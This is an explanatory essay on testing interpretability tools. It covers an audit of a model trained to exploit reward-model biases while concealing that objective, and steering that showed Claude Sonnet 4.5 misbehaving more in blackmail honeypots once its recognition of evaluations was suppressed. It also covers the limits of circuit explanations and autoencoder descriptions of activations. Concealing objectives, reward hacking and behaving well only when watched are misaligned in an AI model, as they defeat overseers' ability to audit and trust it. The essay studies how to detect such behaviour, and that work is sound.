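A test stops being new once researchers use it to choose which tools to keep. If they discard every tool that fails, selection explains why the remaining tools pass, so the researchers need a different test.

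### An audit for a hidden objective

Unlike most feature benchmarks, an audit doesn't give investigators a labelled concept to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). These included a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

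Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so their success doesn't show that they needed the model's internals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the tools by giving the investigation to AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented reward-model biases. Some agents could use a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. All the results depended on what training data the agent could search:

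| Searchable training data | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | Some successes |
| Pretraining text, including the invented documents | The best results without it | No improvement |
| Pretraining text and later training data | Worse than with pretraining text alone | More successes |

Only the agents that succeeded without training data clearly needed the model's internals. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they tended to assume the problem came from later training and searched there.

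SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In earlier work by other researchers, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. This raised the suspicion that the first SAE had helped mainly by letting agents search its training data.

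The audit was a new kind of test for the autoencoder, because its training had rewarded only accurate reconstruction. But the test depended partly on already knowing the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The outputs of autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias, and an investigator who didn't know the answer would have had less reason to choose the earlier layer. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, though it finalized the rules before grading all the runs.

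### Steering against evaluation awareness

Interventions test a different kind of prediction. If a direction in the activations represents something the model uses, changing it should change the behaviour that depends on it.

In one such test, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it recognising evaluations, which raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

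The researchers tried to suppress this recognition by steering the model with SAE features related to evaluations, and with directions calculated from contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fiction and another calling it real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes both methods. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the effects on longer audits and on "honeypot" scenarios, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it also misbehaved more.

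This showed that the 0% score depended partly on something along those directions, so Anthropic could not assume that the model would behave as well in ordinary use. The result is useful even if nobody knows exactly what the directions represent. The 8% figure isn't the model's true rate either, because suppression was only partial and steering may put a model into states that never occur naturally.

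The result also leaves open whether the directions represent only evaluation awareness. A feature for AI safety might represent some of the model's caution as well as its suspicion that it is being tested. Removing both would reduce talk of testing and increase misbehaviour, as the researchers observed. Researchers could separate the explanations by steering the model in situations it already treats as real. Its behaviour there should hardly change if the direction represents only recognition of tests, but it should misbehave more if the direction also represents caution. They could also make the test scenarios more realistic, without directly editing the activations, and see whether misalignment rises by a similar amount.

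The effect may also differ between models. In a later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

Erramilli showed in August 2026 that steering with a mixed direction can look successful if only the target is measured. He trained a small transformer on sequences generated by two independent hidden processes, chosen so that the correct estimate of each process's state could be calculated exactly. He then tried to steer the transformer's estimate for one process without changing the other, but deliberately added half of the second process's direction to the first's. This mixed direction reduced the error on the target from 25.02 to 4.81, which was 94% of the improvement from the correct direction, which reduced it to 3.56. But unwanted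 movement in the other estimate more than doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079.

Erramilli concludes that controlling behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Supporting a claim about the mechanism requires an independent reference, such as a network compiled from a known program. But control is still informative, because less accurate estimates of the target led to worse control across the ten estimation methods in his experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

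Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction using Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal claims. For example, steering that produces refusals on the tested prompts may not work against a new jailbreak. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the method supported.

### Many explanations for one network

A stricter test examines the steps of a computation as well as its result. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network computes XOR ("one or the other, but not both") from inputs $A$ and $B$ like this:

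$$p = A \text{ or } B, \qquad q = A \text{ and } B, \qquad \text{output} = p \text{ and not } q$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so the output is 0. For $(1, 0)$, $q$ is 0. The researcher runs the network on $(1, 0)$, records the activations thought to represent $q$, and copies them into a run on $(1, 1)$. If the explanation is right, the output should change from 0 to 1. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score an explanation by the share of these swaps that give the predicted output.

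Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether tests like this leave only one explanation. They trained a network small enough to search almost exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network, that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 altogether.

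Méloux and colleagues then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations were incompatible with each other. Choosing the simplest still left more than one, and the researchers ask why one extra neuron should be enough to rule out a completely different explanation.

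Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced this number, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so the tests had few chances to separate one explanation from another. A language model receives far more varied inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but say that someone would have to show this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an existing case of the problem, in which two teams studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations that each appeared valid.

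Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network can accept multiple explanations of it. But multiple explanations are a problem for anyone claiming that a tool has found the variables the network uses.

The problem gets worse if researchers can also choose how to translate activations into variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on almost any network that solves the task, if there is no limit on the translation. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. A complex enough translation can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from the activations, computes the algorithm's answer, and selects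 an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Using a flexible nonlinear translation, they matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They also matched it to trained models too small to do the task.

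Those perfect scores came from held-out sentences that used the same names as the training examples. A modest change to the test, using different names, made the translation fail. More data of the same kind had not exposed this problem.

Linear translations are much less flexible. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

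*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for the linear restriction. It reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. However, researchers who use only linear methods are unlikely to find a variable stored that way. The history of Othello-GPT suggests a compromise. When only a nonlinear probe works, researchers should look for a different variable that a linear probe can read before they conclude that the model stores the original one nonlinearly. They should also set the limits on the translation in advance and run the same procedure on a randomised network.

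### Whether the answer comes from the model or the tool

An interpretability tool powerful enough to solve a task can produce the answer on its own instead of reading it from the model being studied. Natural language autoencoders are open to this problem because both halves are language models.

The first half, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second half, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together and measure the result by the fraction of variance explained,

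$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in their study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't depend on whether the text is readable. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into gibberish even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both halves on the summaries it wrote. This made the descriptions readable, but their vocabulary comes partly from another model's guess about the right concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

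They also warn that the verbalizer could make inferences of its own and "describe structure that is not actually present". It does produce false details: given a text about Korean history, it named a historical source that does not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction and other scores improved.

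The reconstructor provides a partial check on the verbalizer's claims, because deleting a claim that reflects something in the activation should make reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers could only check claims about the input text. Auditors want to know how often the verbalizer is wrong about the model's reasoning, which is still unknown.

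For evaluation awareness, they tested whether the descriptions changed when the model's belief should have changed. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and marked the response as aware if any description referred to a test. This happened in only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

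These results make it unlikely that the verbalizer generates descriptions of awareness at random. They don't show that the model holds a belief about being tested, since the verbalizer might respond to anything in the activation that is typical of test questions. For example, some descriptions named the benchmark the question came from. A model could represent the style of an exam question without that information affecting its behavior. The measure also missed some real cases, since on the blackmail test it found awareness less often than the model's output explicitly stated it.

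The best evidence comes from predictions about something other than activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Although the verbalizer could have produced a false account of Russian users, these examples existed independently of it.

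Editing the descriptions gave weaker support. When Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse and steered with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

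Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions slightly, the oracles' scores shifted by up to 10% in either direction. The activations were the same, so the difference must have come from the oracles. Rewording questions is therefore one way to detect answers that come from the tool.

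The audit deserves a similar check, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective and may have mentioned the Oxford study from its own memory rather than from the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, since the information still came from the model's weights, but it matters for a claim about what the model was computing at that moment. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against that explanation, since a verbalizer that relied only on its memory should have mentioned the biases at either layer.

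*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concludes from the verbalizer's opacity that researchers should choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. The Russian case suggests that researchers can instead use a tool they don't fully understand to generate hypotheses, then test them by other means. In another example, the descriptions suggested that the model had ignored a faulty calculator's answer of 492 because it had already worked out 491. A separate analysis of SAE features found an "ends in 91" feature that was active before the model used the calculator.

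### What to change after a failed test

A failed test doesn't reveal by itself whether the fault lies in the tasks, the method or the researcher's idea of what to look for. The kind of failure often suggests where to start:

| What happens | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Rival tools score the same on every task | **Tasks:** add some on which the tools should disagree |
| A random baseline scores almost as well as the tool | **Tasks:** use a score that learned features are needed to achieve |
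| The tool fails on a new kind of example, but succeeds after training on more varied ones | **Tasks:** widen the examples and keep another kind for testing |
| The tool still fails after training on more varied examples | **Method** |
| A feature predicts its concept, but changing it does nothing or disturbs unrelated behaviour | **Method** |
| The result depends on the random seed or the wording of a question | **Method** |
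| Only a very flexible probe or translation can find the variable | **Target:** look for a variable with a simpler relationship to the activations |
| Incompatible explanations pass every intervention anyone can think of | **Target:** decide which differences between them matter |
| Researchers keep redefining the concept to accommodate exceptions | **Target:** state a definition that could turn out to be wrong |

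The deception probe trained on role-play belongs in the third row because its training examples were too narrow. Better data would not have helped with "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT, because the variable itself was wrong.

Some failures need only a small correction. Erramilli used gradients to predict the effects of interventions on his small transformer. The real effects of large interventions were smaller than the gradients implied, so the predictions explained only 82% of the variation in held-out results. Multiplying every prediction by one fitted number raised this to 96%. If a correction like this still leaves a consistent pattern of errors on held-out interventions, he recommends adding interactions between components or choosing different units. He needed an interaction for GPT-2's handling of sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. For refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, a corrected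 model without interactions explained 98% of the variation, and adding interactions brought no detectable improvement.

How precisely researchers need to define the target depends on what they want to do. According to Joshi and colleagues, a tool for yes-or-no classification can mix the model's variables in any reversible linear way, since a classifier can undo the mixing. Steering may require only separating a group of related variables from the rest, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual variables. A developer who wants to detect deception could therefore use either of two tools that divide the concept differently, provided that both detect new kinds of deception, but removing one deceptive habit without affecting anything else would require finding out which division the model uses.
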